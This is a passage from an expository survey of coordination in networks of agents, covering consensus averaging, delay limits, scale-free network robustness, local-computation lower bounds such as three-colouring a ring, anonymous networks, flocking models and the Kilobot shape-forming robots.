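Many real networks have *hubs*, agents with far more links than the rest. The physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert explained how hubs form as a network grows. In their model, each new agent links to m existing agents, chosen with probability proportional to the number of links they already have, so well-connected agents gain more. The share of agents with d links then falls off as 2m²/d³. A network whose link counts follow such a power law is called *scale-free*.

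Averaging can be slow even when hubs keep routes short. In a star of 100 agents, where one hub links to each of the others, no two agents are more than two hops apart. The hub has 99 neighbours, so the Metropolis rule gives every link a weight of 1/100, and reducing disagreement a hundredfold takes about 460 rounds.

Agents could use larger weights, but these cause trouble if messages take time to arrive. Suppose that every agent reacts to differences that are τ time units old. If it moves fast relative to the delay, it keeps correcting a difference that has already gone, and overshoots. Olfati-Saber and Murray proved that on a connected two-way network the agents reach the average if and only if

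τ < π/(2λₙ)

where λₙ is the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. The pattern that belongs to λₙ is the one that reacts most quickly. At the limit it oscillates with a period of 2π/λₙ, so each correction arrives exactly a quarter of a cycle late and the oscillation never dies out. For two agents with one link, λₙ is 2 and the delay must stay below 0.79.

Each agent must also compare its neighbours' old values with its own value from the same moment. If it uses its current value instead, the sum of the agents' values can change and they can fail to reach the average, so each agent has to know the delay and store its own past values.

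λₙ is larger than the largest degree in the network and at most twice as large. Agents that know an upper bound d on all degrees can therefore be sure of agreement if the delay is below π/(4d), without knowing anything else about the graph. The same relation shows what hubs cost:

| 100 agents | λ₂ | λₙ | Largest delay | λₙ/λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.0039 | 4 | 0.39 | 1,014 |
| Grid with joined edges | 0.38 | 8 | 0.20 | 21 |
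| Random, four neighbours each | about 0.5 | about 7.5 | 0.21 | about 14 |
| Star | 1 | 100 | 0.016 | 100 |
| Complete graph | 100 | 100 | 0.016 | 1 |

In a Barabási–Albert network of 10,000 agents with m = 2, the largest hub has about 200 links, so the tolerable delay is under 0.008. That is more than 25 times shorter than in a random network with the same number of links spread evenly. Olfati-Saber and colleagues conclude that engineers should avoid high-degree nodes in networks built for consensus. Small-world networks do much better because they have no large hubs. In Olfati-Saber's simulations, rewiring raised λₙ by less than a factor of two and λ₂ by a factor of up to 1,500.

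Extra information can also destabilise a formation of vehicles with momentum. Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe a formation with delayed control that is stable until vehicle 1 also uses its position relative to vehicle 6. The added link destabilises the formation by changing the eigenvalues of the graph.

A network with hubs can tolerate a longer delay if all its agents react more slowly. Slowing them tenfold divides both λ₂ and λₙ by ten. The ratio λₙ/λ₂, in the last column of the table, therefore limits the speed of agreement under a given delay. By this measure the complete graph is the best network and the star is among the worst.

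The same ratio, r = λₙ/λ₂, determines how fast averaging in rounds converges when every link has the same weight. The best common weight, 2/(λ₂ + λₙ), multiplies the disagreement by (r − 1)/(r + 1) in each round. Reducing the disagreement by a factor of 100 takes about 14,000 rounds on Olfati-Saber's regular ring of 1,000 agents and fewer than 20 on the rewired ring. Agents can choose this weight only on rung 4 of the ladder.

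**Synchronisation.** Fireflies that flash together, neurons that fire together and the generators of a power grid are all coupled oscillators. In the standard model, named after the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto, each oscillator has a phase θ and a natural frequency ω, and moves according to

dθᵢ/dt = κ Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) + ωᵢ

with the sum over its neighbours and κ as the strength of the coupling. For small differences the sine is nearly equal to the difference itself. As Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out, the model then becomes the averaging rule with a constant push added for each agent. Near synchrony, λ₂ therefore measures how fast the phases align.

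Chaotic oscillators are harder to synchronise, because coupling that is too strong can destroy synchrony just as coupling that is too weak can. Louis Pecora and Thomas Carroll gave a general condition in 1998. Each pattern of deviation from synchrony behaves like a single oscillator with an effective coupling of κλ, where λ is the Laplacian eigenvalue of that pattern. For many oscillators, the pattern dies out only if κλ lies between two numbers a and b, which depend on the oscillator and not on the network. This must hold for every eigenvalue from λ₂ to λₙ, so a suitable κ exists only if λₙ/λ₂ is below b/a. If b is 25 times a, the grid and the random network in the table can synchronise, but the ring and the star cannot at any coupling strength.

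### When agents drop out

When an agent fails, the network loses the value it currently holds. Suppose that agent 4 on the line of four leaves after the first round, when it holds 16. The other three hold 1.33, 4 and 10.67 and will agree on 5.33, whereas the original mean was 8 and the mean of their own starting values was 4. If agent 2 leaves instead, agent 1 has no neighbours left, and the network splits.

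Whether a large network splits depends on which agents it loses. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared a scale-free Barabási–Albert network with a random one, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They removed nodes either at random or in order of degree, starting with the highest. Removing 5% of the nodes at random did not change the average distance between nodes in the scale-free network, since most nodes have few links and lie on few routes. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled that distance. The scale-free network broke into small fragments after losing about 18% of its nodes in order of degree, while the random network held together until it had lost 28%.

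The same paper tested real networks. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, randomly removing 2.5% of the nodes had no effect on distances, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled them. The network broke up when the best-connected 3% or so were removed, and a sample of 325,729 web pages broke up at 6.7%.

The original paper also wrongly reported that random networks fall apart when 28% of their nodes are lost at random, which would make them much weaker than scale-free ones. *Nature* published a correction, the *Erratum* (2001), the following January. *Robustness and Evolution of Scale-Free Networks in Biology*, a student project by Gootenberg (2011), describes the corrected curves, in which random networks are nearly as robust to random failure as scale-free ones. Gootenberg's own simulations, with about 3,000 nodes, partly disagreed and showed random networks collapsing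 earlier.

In a random network with an average degree of 4, someone who follows a link to a new node finds on average four further links there. After a random loss of a fraction f of the network, an average of 4(1 − f) of those links still work. A large connected part survives as long as this number is above 1, which is the case until the loss reaches 75%.

In a scale-free network, a link is likely to lead to a hub, which has many further links. *Resilience of the internet to random breakdowns* shows that if the exponent of the power law is 3 or less, no level of random loss breaks up an infinite network. Real networks are finite, and the advantage is smaller in practice than the theory suggests. Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume reviewed these results in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, with full proofs and new experiments. They concluded that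 the results are true, but that the differences between failures and attacks, and between the two kinds of network, are much less striking than researchers generally believe.

Researchers also disagree about how many real networks are scale-free. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2018) fitted power laws to 927 network data sets and compared the fits with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution. Only 4% met their strictest criteria, which include an exponent between 2 and 3 and no alternative that fits better. About half (52%) showed only the weakest possible evidence, which requires that no alternative fits better than a power law for at least half of the graphs derived from a data set, even if the power law itself fits badly. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free, while a few technological and biological networks were strongly scale-free.

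Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied that real data never follow a pure power law. Their definition allows deviations as long as the tail has the same exponent, and by this standard scale-free networks are "definitely not as rare" as they seem when a pure power law is required. The two groups disagree mostly about what should count as a power law. For coordination, the exact law matters less than whether the network has hubs, and Broido and Clauset also found that degree distributions are generally heavy-tailed.

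All these studies test only whether the remaining nodes stay connected. The speed of agreement can drop sharply long before the network splits, because a single link between two halves keeps it connected. Algebraic connectivity (λ₂) reflects both speed and connectedness to some extent, because λ₂ is never larger than the smallest number of agents whose loss can split the network (except in a complete graph, which cannot be split this way). Olfati-Saber's rewired network has a λ₂ of 3.3, so at least four agents must fail before it can split.

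A low λ₂ does not mean that agent failures can easily split a network. The regular ring, before rewiring, has a λ₂ of only 0.0022, but it splits only if at least ten agents fail, five in a row at each of two places. The rewired network probably contains a few agents with only five links, and any one of them would be isolated if its five neighbours failed. Tolerance of agents that lie, rather than leave, depends on a stricter property, r-robustness, which the section on hostile neighbours covers.

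### Sparse networks that average exactly

If the network is fixed and each link has the same weight in both directions, agents can reach the exact average in a finite number of rounds only if every agent is linked to every other. If the network changes from round to round, they can reach it without all of those links.

Four agents again start with the values 0, 4, 8 and 20. In the first round agents 1 and 2 average their values, as do agents 3 and 4, which gives 2, 2, 14 and 14. In the second round agent 1 averages with agent 3, and agent 2 with agent 4. All four now hold exactly 8. With 1,024 agents the same scheme takes ten rounds and each agent sends one message per round, although the network is not connected in any single round.

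Pairing works only if the number of agents is a power of two. *On graphs with finite-time consensus and their use in gradient tracking* (2023) describes a more general design based on the factors of the number of agents. Since 20 = 2 × 2 × 5, 20 agents can average first in pairs, then in different pairs, then in groups of five. This takes three rounds, and no agent has more than four neighbours in any round. By the same rule, 100 agents need four rounds, compared with 3,500 on the ring. If the number of agents is prime, this design puts them all in one group. *Sparse factorization of the square all-ones matrix of arbitrary order* (2024) gives sparse sequences for any number of agents, including primes.

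These designs require agents to know much more than the Metropolis rule does. Every agent must know how many agents there are, its own place in the numbering and which round it is, and be able to reach whichever partners the schedule assigns. The schedule also has no spare rounds to make up for a failed exchange. If the link between agents 2 and 4 fails in the second round of the example, the values end at 8, 2, 8 and 14.

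Agents that cannot choose their links can still vary the weights on them. *Learned Finite-Time Consensus for Distributed Optimization* (Fainman and Vlaski, 2024) shows that agents on an unknown network can learn a sequence of mixing matrices that yields the exact average in finitely many rounds. They learn it together, without a central computer, by factorising the matrix that replaces every value with the average. A follow-up, *Decentralized Learning with Approximate Finite-Time Consensus* (Fainman and Vlaski, 2025), studies sequences that reach the average only approximately, and how the remaining error affects distributed learning. Such sequences need no particular graph structure or prior knowledge, but the links still limit how quickly they can finish. On a ring of 100 agents, no sequence can reach the exact average in fewer than 50 rounds, the ring's diameter.

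## What agents cannot learn from local information

On a ring of 100 agents, no averaging scheme reaches the exact mean in fewer than 50 rounds, because an agent cannot use a value it has not yet received. Computer scientists isolate this limit in the LOCAL model, mentioned in the first section. In this model, all agents act in common rounds, each has a unique name, no message gets lost, and messages and computations can be of any size.

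*Local Computation* (Kuhn, Moscibroda and Wattenhofer, 2010) explains that an agent under these conditions can do no better than send everything it knows to all its neighbours in every round. After t rounds it knows the names and starting values of all agents within t hops and almost all the links among them, but nothing about what lies further away. This knowledge is the agent's *view*. A deterministic rule that runs for t rounds is therefore a list that assigns an output to every possible view. Any task that is impossible in t rounds here is also impossible in t rounds in a real network, where messages are short and sometimes go missing.

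### Two agents with the same view

Agents with the same view must give the same output, and an agent must give the same output in any two networks it cannot tell apart. Most proofs about the limits of local information use this *indistinguishability argument*.

Suppose 100 agents in a line must agree on a value that at least one of them held at the start. If all hold the same value, they must choose it. Now let the left half hold 0 and the right half hold 1. For 49 rounds the agent at the left end hears only of zeros, just as it would if every agent held 0, so if it decides by then it must choose 0. The agent at the right end must choose 1 for the same reason. The agents therefore need at least 50 rounds to agree. In any network, the same argument applied to the two agents that are furthest apart shows that agreement takes at least half as many rounds as the network's diameter.

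Leader election has a similar limit. Suppose that some rule elects a leader in 24 rounds in any ring of 100 agents, and that it runs on one ring with the names 1 to 100 and another with the names 101 to 200. In each ring, the winner has seen only itself and the 24 agents on each side, 49 in all. A third ring of 100 agents can contain both of these stretches, and in it both winners see the same as before, so both become leader. The election therefore takes at least 25 rounds, which is again half the diameter. *Improved Deterministic Leader Election in Diameter-Two Networks* (2023) cites a proof that randomised election also needs a number of rounds proportional to the diameter.

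Balliu, d'Amore and Olivetti (2026) point out in *Distributed Lower Bounds via Automatic Self-Reduction* that any solvable task can also be solved in a number of rounds proportional to the network's diameter. By then every agent knows the whole network and can work out the same solution as everyone else.

Some tasks need this many rounds even though each agent can check its part of the result with its neighbours. One example is colouring a ring with two colours so that neighbours differ. One agent's colour determines all the others, so two agents on opposite sides must have the same colour if the distance between them is even and different colours if it is odd. Neither agent can tell from local information whether that distance is even or odd.

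### Colouring a ring with three colours

With a third colour, agents no longer have to coordinate across the whole ring, and the task becomes almost local. The method comes from Richard Cole and Uzi Vishkin. Each agent starts with its name as its label and must know which of its two neighbours is next in a direction that all agents share. In each round it does the following:

1. It writes its own label and the next agent's label in binary.
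2. It finds the lowest position k at which the two differ, counting from 0 on the right.
3. It takes 2k + b as its new label, where b is its own bit at that position.

An agent labelled 22 (10110 in binary) has a neighbour labelled 18 (10010). Counting from 0 at the right, the labels first differ at position 2, where the agent's own bit is 1, so its new label is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Neighbours never end up with the same label. If they found different positions, their new labels differ. If both found position k, their bits at k differ, because the first agent chose k as a position where its label differs from its neighbour's.

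Here five agents, A to E, form a ring, and each compares its label with the one to its right (E compares with A):

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 22 | 18 | 50 | 7 | 35 |
| After round 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Label 5 changes | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Label 4 changes | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Label 3 changes | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The step cannot guarantee fewer than six different labels, so the last three rounds work differently. In the first, all agents with the label 5 switch to the smallest of 0, 1 and 2 that neither neighbour holds. They can switch at the same time because no two of them are neighbours. Agents with the label 4 do the same in the next round, and agents with the label 3 in the last.

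Labels shrink quickly because a label of 20 bits has only 20 positions. In a ring of a million agents named 0 to 999,999, the largest possible label falls to 39 after one round, then to 11, 7 and 5 in the next three. Three final rounds complete the colouring, so it takes seven rounds in total, although the ring's diameter is 500,000. Seven rounds are enough for any names of up to 64 bits. To be sure when to stop, the agents must know a bound on the length of the names, which is the kind of knowledge on rung 3.

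The number of rounds grows with log* n, the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, before the result is at most 1. For 65,536 the results are 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* is 4. *Exact bounds for distributed graph colouring* (2015) notes that log* n is at most 5 for every n below 10^19728, so it is constant for all practical purposes.

### Why no rule colours a ring faster

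Nathan Linial proved in *Locality in distributed graph algorithms* (1992) that the log* n cannot be avoided. Laurinharju and Suomela give a short proof in *Linial's Lower Bound Made Easy* (2014). Suppose some rule colours every ring with three colours in one round. An agent's colour then depends on one neighbour's name, its own and the other neighbour's, in that order. It is enough to look at stretches of the ring where the names increase.

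- **Hide the third name.** From the first two names, a and b, one can still list the colours that the rule might give, by trying every larger name in third place. Three colours allow 2³ = 8 different lists.
- **The lists also differ between neighbours.** Suppose that the names a, b and c follow one another. The colour for (a, b, c) is on the list for (a, b). If (b, c) had the same list, some name d would give (b, c, d) that same colour. In a ring where a, b, c and d stand in a row, b and c would then be neighbours with the same colour, which the rule does not allow.
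- **Hide the second name.** The same step turns 8 lists into 2⁸ = 256 lists of lists, each now depending on a single name. Any two names can be neighbours, so all names need different ones.

A one-round rule can therefore work only for rings of up to 256 agents. Every further round adds two names to the view, and so two more exponentials to the limit, which is 2 to the power 2²⁵⁶ for two rounds. In general the proof gives at least log*(n)/2 − 1 rounds. *Exact bounds for distributed graph colouring* compares this with an upper bound of log*(n)/2 + 3, so the best possible rule is known to within four rounds. Random choices do not help here either. In *New Hardness Results for the LOCAL Model via a Simple Self-Reduction*, Balliu, Casagrande and colleagues (2025) credit Naor (1991) with extending the lower bound to randomised rules.

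Agents in any network can find a colouring with Δ + 1 colours, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has, because an agent's neighbours can use at most Δ of them. *Distributed (Δ+1)-Coloring in O(√Δ+log∗ n) Rounds* (2026) gives a deterministic method that takes O(√Δ + log* n) rounds for n agents. Whether the √Δ term can be improved is an open question.

### Tasks between local and global

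Kuhn and colleagues asked whether some natural tasks are neither nearly local, like colouring a ring, nor global, like electing a leader. They found several:

- A maximal independent set, which the first section defined, can serve to choose local coordinators, since every other agent has one next to it.
- A *maximal matching* pairs up linked agents, each with at most one partner, until no two unpaired agents are neighbours.
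- A *vertex cover* is a set of agents that includes at least one end of every link, for example to monitor all traffic. The task is to keep it within a constant factor of the smallest possible size.

The table gives the growth in the number of rounds for agents that may make random choices:

| Task | Rounds needed | Rounds known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Three colours on a ring | log* n | log* n |
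| Vertex cover within a constant factor | √(log n / log log n) | log n / log log n |
| Maximal matching | √(log n) | log n |
| Maximal independent set | log n / log log n | log n |
| Leader, exact average | diameter | diameter |

The lower bound for vertex covers also comes from an indistinguishability argument. Kuhn and colleagues built networks containing a very large group of agents with no links among themselves, so the few agents outside the group could cover every link. But each agent in the group has an outside neighbour whose surroundings look the same as its own for k hops. If names are assigned at random, both ends of that link join the cover with the same probability after k rounds. At least one of them must join, so this probability is at least 1/2, and on average at least half of the large group joins without being needed. The original proof was hard to follow, and *A Breezing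 Proof of the KMW Bound* (Coupette and Lenzen, 2020) gives a much simpler one.

For some years researchers believed that these networks gave a stronger bound, min(log Δ, √(log n)). An error was then found in a draft, and a faster method for vertex covers later showed that the bound was false for that task. Khoury and Schild (2025), in *Round Elimination via Self-Reduction*, have since proved the bound for maximal matchings, the first improvement in terms of n in more than two decades. They show how to turn any rule with r rounds into one with r − 1 rounds that leaves only a constant factor more agents unmatched. Repeating this down to zero rounds, where agents have exchanged nothing, shows that a fast rule must leave many agents unmatched. In a suitable network, two of those agents are neighbours, so the matching is not maximal.

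*No Truly Sublogarithmic-Round Algorithm for Distributed MIS in the LOCAL Model* (Khoury and Schild, October 2026) nearly settled how many rounds agents need to find a maximal independent set. Its lower bound holds even for agents that know n exactly, and it shows that a randomised method from 1986, which takes about log n rounds, is close to the best possible. The gaps for matchings and vertex covers remain.

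These results describe how the number of rounds needed grows, and they give little information about any particular network. The lower bound for matchings includes a constant factor of 10⁻¹⁰, so it is less than one round for any network that anyone could build. The diameter bounds don't have this problem and apply directly to a line of 100 robots.

### Agents without names

The methods described so far in this section assume that agents have unique names. Without names, as the first section showed, two identical agents that share a link cannot elect a leader by a deterministic rule, because they are always in the same state as each other. The same holds for a ring of identical agents, because if one declares itself leader, they all do. According to the lecture notes *Leader Election*, this is true even when the agents know the size of the ring.

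The argument in Angluin's *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors* (1980) uses a ring of four agents. As Itai and Rodeh summarise it in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, opposite agents are always in the same state, so if one becomes leader, the other does too.

The obstacle is symmetry, which many networks lack. In a star, the hub can tell from its degree that it is the hub. *What can be computed in average anonymous networks?* (Rybicki, Verbitsky and Zhukovskii, 2026) shows that in almost all sufficiently dense random networks, agents can create unique names in a single round. Each agent sends its degree to its neighbours and computes a short name from the degrees it receives. In a ring, or in a grid with opposite edges joined, every agent has the same degree, so exchanging degrees does not distinguish them.

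### What nameless agents can compute

Agents that cannot elect a leader can still compute a good deal together. Hendrickx and colleagues worked out how much such agents can compute if they are deterministic and have no global information.

Three agents on a ring start with the values 1, 0, 0, and six agents on a larger ring start with 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Each agent on the small ring has two counterparts on the large one that start with the same value and have neighbours with the same values. Counterparts receive the same messages and always stay in the same state, so they must give the same answer. No rule can therefore determine whether exactly one agent holds a 1, since this is true on the small ring and false on the large one. For the same reason, no rule can determine the number of agents, whether the number of ones is even, or whether yes leads no by at least ten votes.

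Hendrickx and colleagues use a second argument, on networks where every agent is linked to every other, to show that the answer cannot depend on which agent holds which value. Together, the two arguments prove that the answer can depend only on the proportions of the starting values, which is the limit mentioned in the first section.

The result of a majority vote depends only on proportions, and agents without identifiers can compute it. Each agent takes the value 2 if it votes yes and 0 otherwise, and all of them run an averaging method that Hendrickx and colleagues designed for agents with limited memory. The method gives the exact mean if that is a whole number, and otherwise the two whole numbers on either side of it. A mean above 1 is a majority for yes, and a mean of exactly 1 is a tie. The same approach works for any condition that can be written as linear inequalities, with rational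 coefficients, between proportions.

Kranakis (1996), in *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks*, reports that nameless agents on a ring of unknown size can compute only constant functions. This seems to contradict the result above, but Kranakis's agents must stop and commit to an answer, while those of Hendrickx and colleagues settle on the right answer but cannot detect that they have done so. An agent that announces "majority no" after t rounds on a small ring where everyone votes no would do the same in the middle of a long stretch of no votes on a huge ring where most agents vote yes.

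### What names, random choices and a known size buy

Names let agents count each other and recognise when the count is complete. *Computation in Anonymous Directed Dynamic Networks* describes a stopping rule for networks whose links may be one-way and change every round but always connect everyone. In each round, agents pass on all the names they know, and an agent stops in the first round t in which it knows at most t names. Until it knows all n names, it learns at least one more in every round, so it stops in round n. Nameless agents with one leader can also count themselves in at most 2n − 1 rounds. For 100 agents, that is up to 199 rounds, compared with 100 when agents have names. In the worst case, a second leader saves one round and further leaders save nothing.

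**Knowing the network's size, or an upper bound on it,** lets anonymous agents determine when they can stop. *Optimal Computation in Anonymous Dynamic Networks* shows that n agents in an always-connected network, with no leader and no knowledge of n, settle on the exact proportion of agents holding each input value within 2n − 2 rounds, but cannot tell that they are done. For 100 agents, this takes at most 198 rounds. If these 100 agents know that there are at most 200 of them, they can stop with certainty after 298 rounds. Agents that know n exactly can also turn proportions into counts, so they can tell whether exactly one of them holds a 1. They still cannot elect a leader on a symmetric ring. The section on choosing gains and step sizes covers how agents can estimate n for themselves.

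**Random choices** break symmetry, but agents need to know the size to be sure of the result. Itai and Rodeh give a method for a one-way ring of n nameless agents, which works in phases of n rounds:

1. Every agent that is still in the running becomes a candidate with probability 1/a, where a is the number still in the running. At first a = n.
2. Each candidate sends a token around the ring. The token returns after n rounds, and every agent counts the tokens that pass.
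3. If there was one candidate, it is the leader. If there were several, only they stay in the running. If there was none, the phase is repeated.

On Angluin's ring of four, the first phase elects a leader with probability 108/256, or 42%. The election takes about 2.2 phases on average, or nine rounds, and the average approaches 2.44 phases on large rings. The method never elects two leaders, but no fixed number of rounds guarantees that it will have elected one.

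Itai and Rodeh prove that if the agents on a ring do not know n, no method that stops can find it with a bounded probability of error, even using random choices. In a long enough ring, some stretch of agents will by chance draw the same numbers as the agents on a small ring, and will stop with the small ring's result. Knowing n to within a factor of two is enough to avoid this problem.

In practice, agents can draw their names at random. If a million agents each draw a 64-bit number, the chance that any two of them match is about one in 37 million. *Optimal Computation in Anonymous Dynamic Networks* objects that the agents need an estimate of n to know how long the names must be, and that safety-critical systems may not tolerate even a small chance of failure. A system may also leave out names because they let others track its agents.

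All these limits apply even when every agent follows its rule and every link works. Faults make some otherwise easy tasks impossible, as the section on faulty or hostile neighbours explains. Colouring and leader election return in the section on language-model agents, as tests of how well those agents coordinate.

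## Moving together and forming shapes by local rules

The results so far take the links as given. Birds, robots and drones respond only to others within sight or radio range, so every move can create or break links. A rule for moving therefore has to keep the network connected as well as use it to coordinate.

### Boids and particles

Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock without scripting each bird's path. He gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules: avoid collisions with nearby boids, match their velocity, and stay close to them. Each rule yields a desired acceleration. A boid's total acceleration is limited, so it uses what is available first to avoid collisions, then to match velocity, then to stay close. An early version averaged the three accelerations instead, but opposite accelerations cancelled out, and a boid could fly straight into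 an obstacle.

In Reynolds's flocking model, each boid (a simulated bird) responds to others within a fixed radius, and closer boids count for more. When Reynolds had every boid steer towards the centre of the whole flock, widely scattered boids all converged on one point at the same time. He concluded that flocking depends on a limited, local view, which also lets a flock split up to pass an obstacle. To lead a flock somewhere, however, he had to give every boid the same target point or direction, which he called the migratory urge.

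Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (1995), kept only the matching of directions. Their particles move at a constant speed on a square whose opposite edges are joined. In each round, particle i takes the heading

θᵢ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

Here ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ is the average direction of all particles within distance r of particle i, including i itself, and Δθ is a random error between −η/2 and η/2. The average is the direction of the sum of the particles' velocity vectors, so headings of 350° and 10° average to 0°, not 180°. A particle needs no compass or knowledge of the network, because it can measure its neighbours' headings relative to its own.

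With 300 particles and little noise (η = 0.1), the outcome depended on density. On a square with sides of 25r, the particles formed groups that moved in different directions. On a square with sides of 5r, they all ended up moving in the same direction.

Noise has a similar threshold. With about a dozen neighbours per particle, a common direction emerged once η fell below about 2.9 radians, which means that each particle could err by up to 83° either way in every round. (The paper gives the density for this threshold as 0.4 particles per unit area, but most of the particle numbers and square sizes it lists work out at 4.)

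Physicists have since disputed whether order appears gradually or in a jump. Vicsek and colleagues saw a gradual change. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) reports the same for up to 131,044 slow particles, while *Phase transitions in systems of self-propelled agents and related network models* shows that the type of change depends on how noise enters the model. If the change is a jump, a flock near the threshold could lose its common direction with little warning.

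### What consensus theory explains

Without noise, this is the plain-mean rule applied to headings. Jadbabaie and colleagues used that to prove that agents' headings align if the agents are jointly connected over successive bounded intervals. Their version differs from the original in two further ways. It averages headings as ordinary numbers between 0° and 360°, so 350° and 10° average to 180°, and the agents need a shared reference direction. It also takes the sequence of links as given, because deriving it from the agents' positions would have made the proof much harder.

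The second simplification matters a great deal. Suppose that particles A, B and C stand in a row, 0.9 apart, and can sense others up to a distance of 1. A heads left, C heads right and B heads up the page. If they move 0.03 per round, A and C turn towards B's heading soon enough that the gaps never exceed 0.98, and all three end up flying the same way. If they move 0.3 per round, both gaps are 1.24 after the first round, when A and C have turned only halfway. They no longer have neighbours, so they fly apart for good. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its condition holds only in the first case.

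Jadbabaie and colleagues also proved that if one agent never changes its heading, all the others adopt it, provided they are linked to that agent often enough. The followers don't need to know which of their neighbours is the leader.

### A flocking law with forces

Real vehicles have momentum and must not collide. Olfati-Saber (2004), in *Flocking for Multi-Agent Dynamic Systems*, a preprint of a journal paper from 2006, gave a law for the acceleration uᵢ of agent i, which has position qᵢ and velocity pᵢ:

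uᵢ = Σⱼ φ(dᵢⱼ) nᵢⱼ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (pⱼ − pᵢ) − c₁(qᵢ − q\*) − c₂(pᵢ − p\*)

The sums run over all agents within a range r.

- The first sum controls spacing. The arrow nᵢⱼ points towards neighbour j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance. The force φ pushes the two apart if they are closer than a preferred distance d and pulls them together if they are further apart. It fades to zero at r. This covers Reynolds's rules on collisions and closeness.
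- The second sum is the averaging rule, applied to velocities. The weight aᵢⱼ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the distance approaches r. It works like friction between neighbours, removing their relative motion but not their common motion.
- The last two terms pull every agent towards a target at position q\* that moves with velocity p\*. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the pull.

Without the target, the group's energy (the potential energy of the spacing forces plus the kinetic energy of the agents' relative motion) never rises, because the friction only removes energy. Olfati-Saber proved that the velocities then converge and that, from almost every starting state, all neighbours settle at the distance d. The proof assumes that the agents stay connected and close together throughout.

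Agents that respond only to neighbours within a distance r usually don't form a single flock. Agents further apart than r exert no force on each other, so nothing brings back a group that has drifted away. In a simulation of 40 agents with random starting positions, Olfati-Saber counted nine small flocks and three single agents at the end, all moving further apart.

Adding the target let him drop the assumption. Every agent stays within √(2H/c₁) of the group's centre, where H is the starting energy, and the velocities converge. In simulation, 150 widely scattered agents formed one flock. In the preprint he conjectured, but did not prove, that the final flock is always connected. The law rules out collisions only if the starting energy is below the amount needed to push two agents into the same spot.

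Olfati-Saber concluded that "flocks need no leaders", since each agent can carry its own copy of the target and no agent has to broadcast it. However, the copies must start out equal and move in the same way, and each agent must know its own position in the coordinates that describe the target. The agents therefore need a shared coordinate system and target motion before they start, but they do not need to know anything about the communication graph.

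### Keeping a moving network connected

Robots can also protect the network directly. Algebraic connectivity, λ₂, falls to zero when a network splits, so they can move in whatever direction keeps it above a minimum. Let the weight wᵢⱼ of each link fade with distance, and let v be the pattern of values that belongs to λ₂, scaled so that its squares add up to 1. Then

λ₂ = Σ wᵢⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

with the sum over all links. If a robot moves slightly, λ₂ changes by the change in each of its links' weights times (vᵢ − vⱼ)², so the robot needs v only for itself and its neighbours.

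Suppose that in the line of three sensors from the first section, the link between A and B has faded to a weight of 0.1 while the link between B and C still has weight 1. Then λ₂ is 0.146, and (vᵢ − vⱼ)² is 1.42 for the weak link and 0.004 for the strong one. Almost all the effort therefore goes into closing the gap between A and B, where the network is at risk of splitting.

λ₂ and v depend on the whole graph, so this is rung 4 knowledge, but the robots can estimate both through messages between neighbours as they move. Bernard (2025), in *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, notes that earlier versions also assumed that robots could see in all directions and shared one frame of reference. His version works with cameras that have a limited field of view and with measurements that each robot makes in its own frame. Six simulated quadrotors kept λ₂ above the minimum while their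 links changed. Bernard leaves recovery after a split to future work. It is a hard problem, because each part of a split network can estimate only its own connectivity.

### How many neighbours starlings follow

All these models use a fixed range. Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues (2007), in *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance*, tested whether birds do too. The team used stereo cameras to photograph ten flocking events above a starling roost in Rome and reconstructed the positions of up to 2,600 birds at a time.

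A starling's nearest neighbour is rarely straight ahead or straight behind. This pattern weakens with each more distant neighbour and disappears after the sixth or seventh. Researchers inferred that each bird is influenced only by its six or seven nearest neighbours.

The average distance to the nearest neighbour varied from 0.68 m in the densest flock to 1.51 m in the sparsest. If birds had a fixed range that held ten neighbours in the densest flock, it would hold only one in the sparsest. The number of neighbours instead stayed at six or seven, with no significant dependence on density. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from the birds' positions and not their reactions, and it covers one species at one site. The birds also shared a landmark, their roost.

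Ballerini and colleagues then simulated a predator attacking flocks. Flocks in which each bird responded to neighbours within a fixed range most often broke into five pieces, while flocks in which each bird responded to a fixed number of neighbours most often stayed whole. Kumar and De (2021), in *Flocking*, simulated groups in open space and also found that a fixed number of neighbours created order more effectively.

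A flock can still split when each bird follows a fixed number of neighbours. If that number is seven, a group of eight that drifts far enough away will follow only its own members. Some links also become one-way, because a straggler follows birds that each have seven closer neighbours and so don't follow it back. The guarantees for two-way links then no longer apply.

### A thousand robots on a table

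In 2014, a team at Harvard University had 1,024 small robots, called Kilobots, arrange themselves into given shapes. A Kilobot slides about on vibration motors and exchanges infrared messages with others up to 10 cm away, about three times its own width. It can estimate the distance to a neighbour from the strength of the signal, but not the direction. The robots start in a tightly packed group and proceed as follows:

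1. A person places four seed robots beside the group. They fix the position and orientation of the shape and the origin of its coordinates.
2. Each robot works out how many hops it is from a seed, using its neighbours' counts. By comparing counts, robots can also tell whether they are on the outer edge. A random choice lets only some of those on the edge set off at a time.
3. A moving robot follows the edge of the group until it reaches the seeds. When it can measure its distance to three stationary robots that know their coordinates and do not stand in a line, it calculates its own.
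4. It compares its position with a picture of the shape. Once inside, it stops when it is about to leave the shape again or when it is next to a stationary robot with the same hop count.

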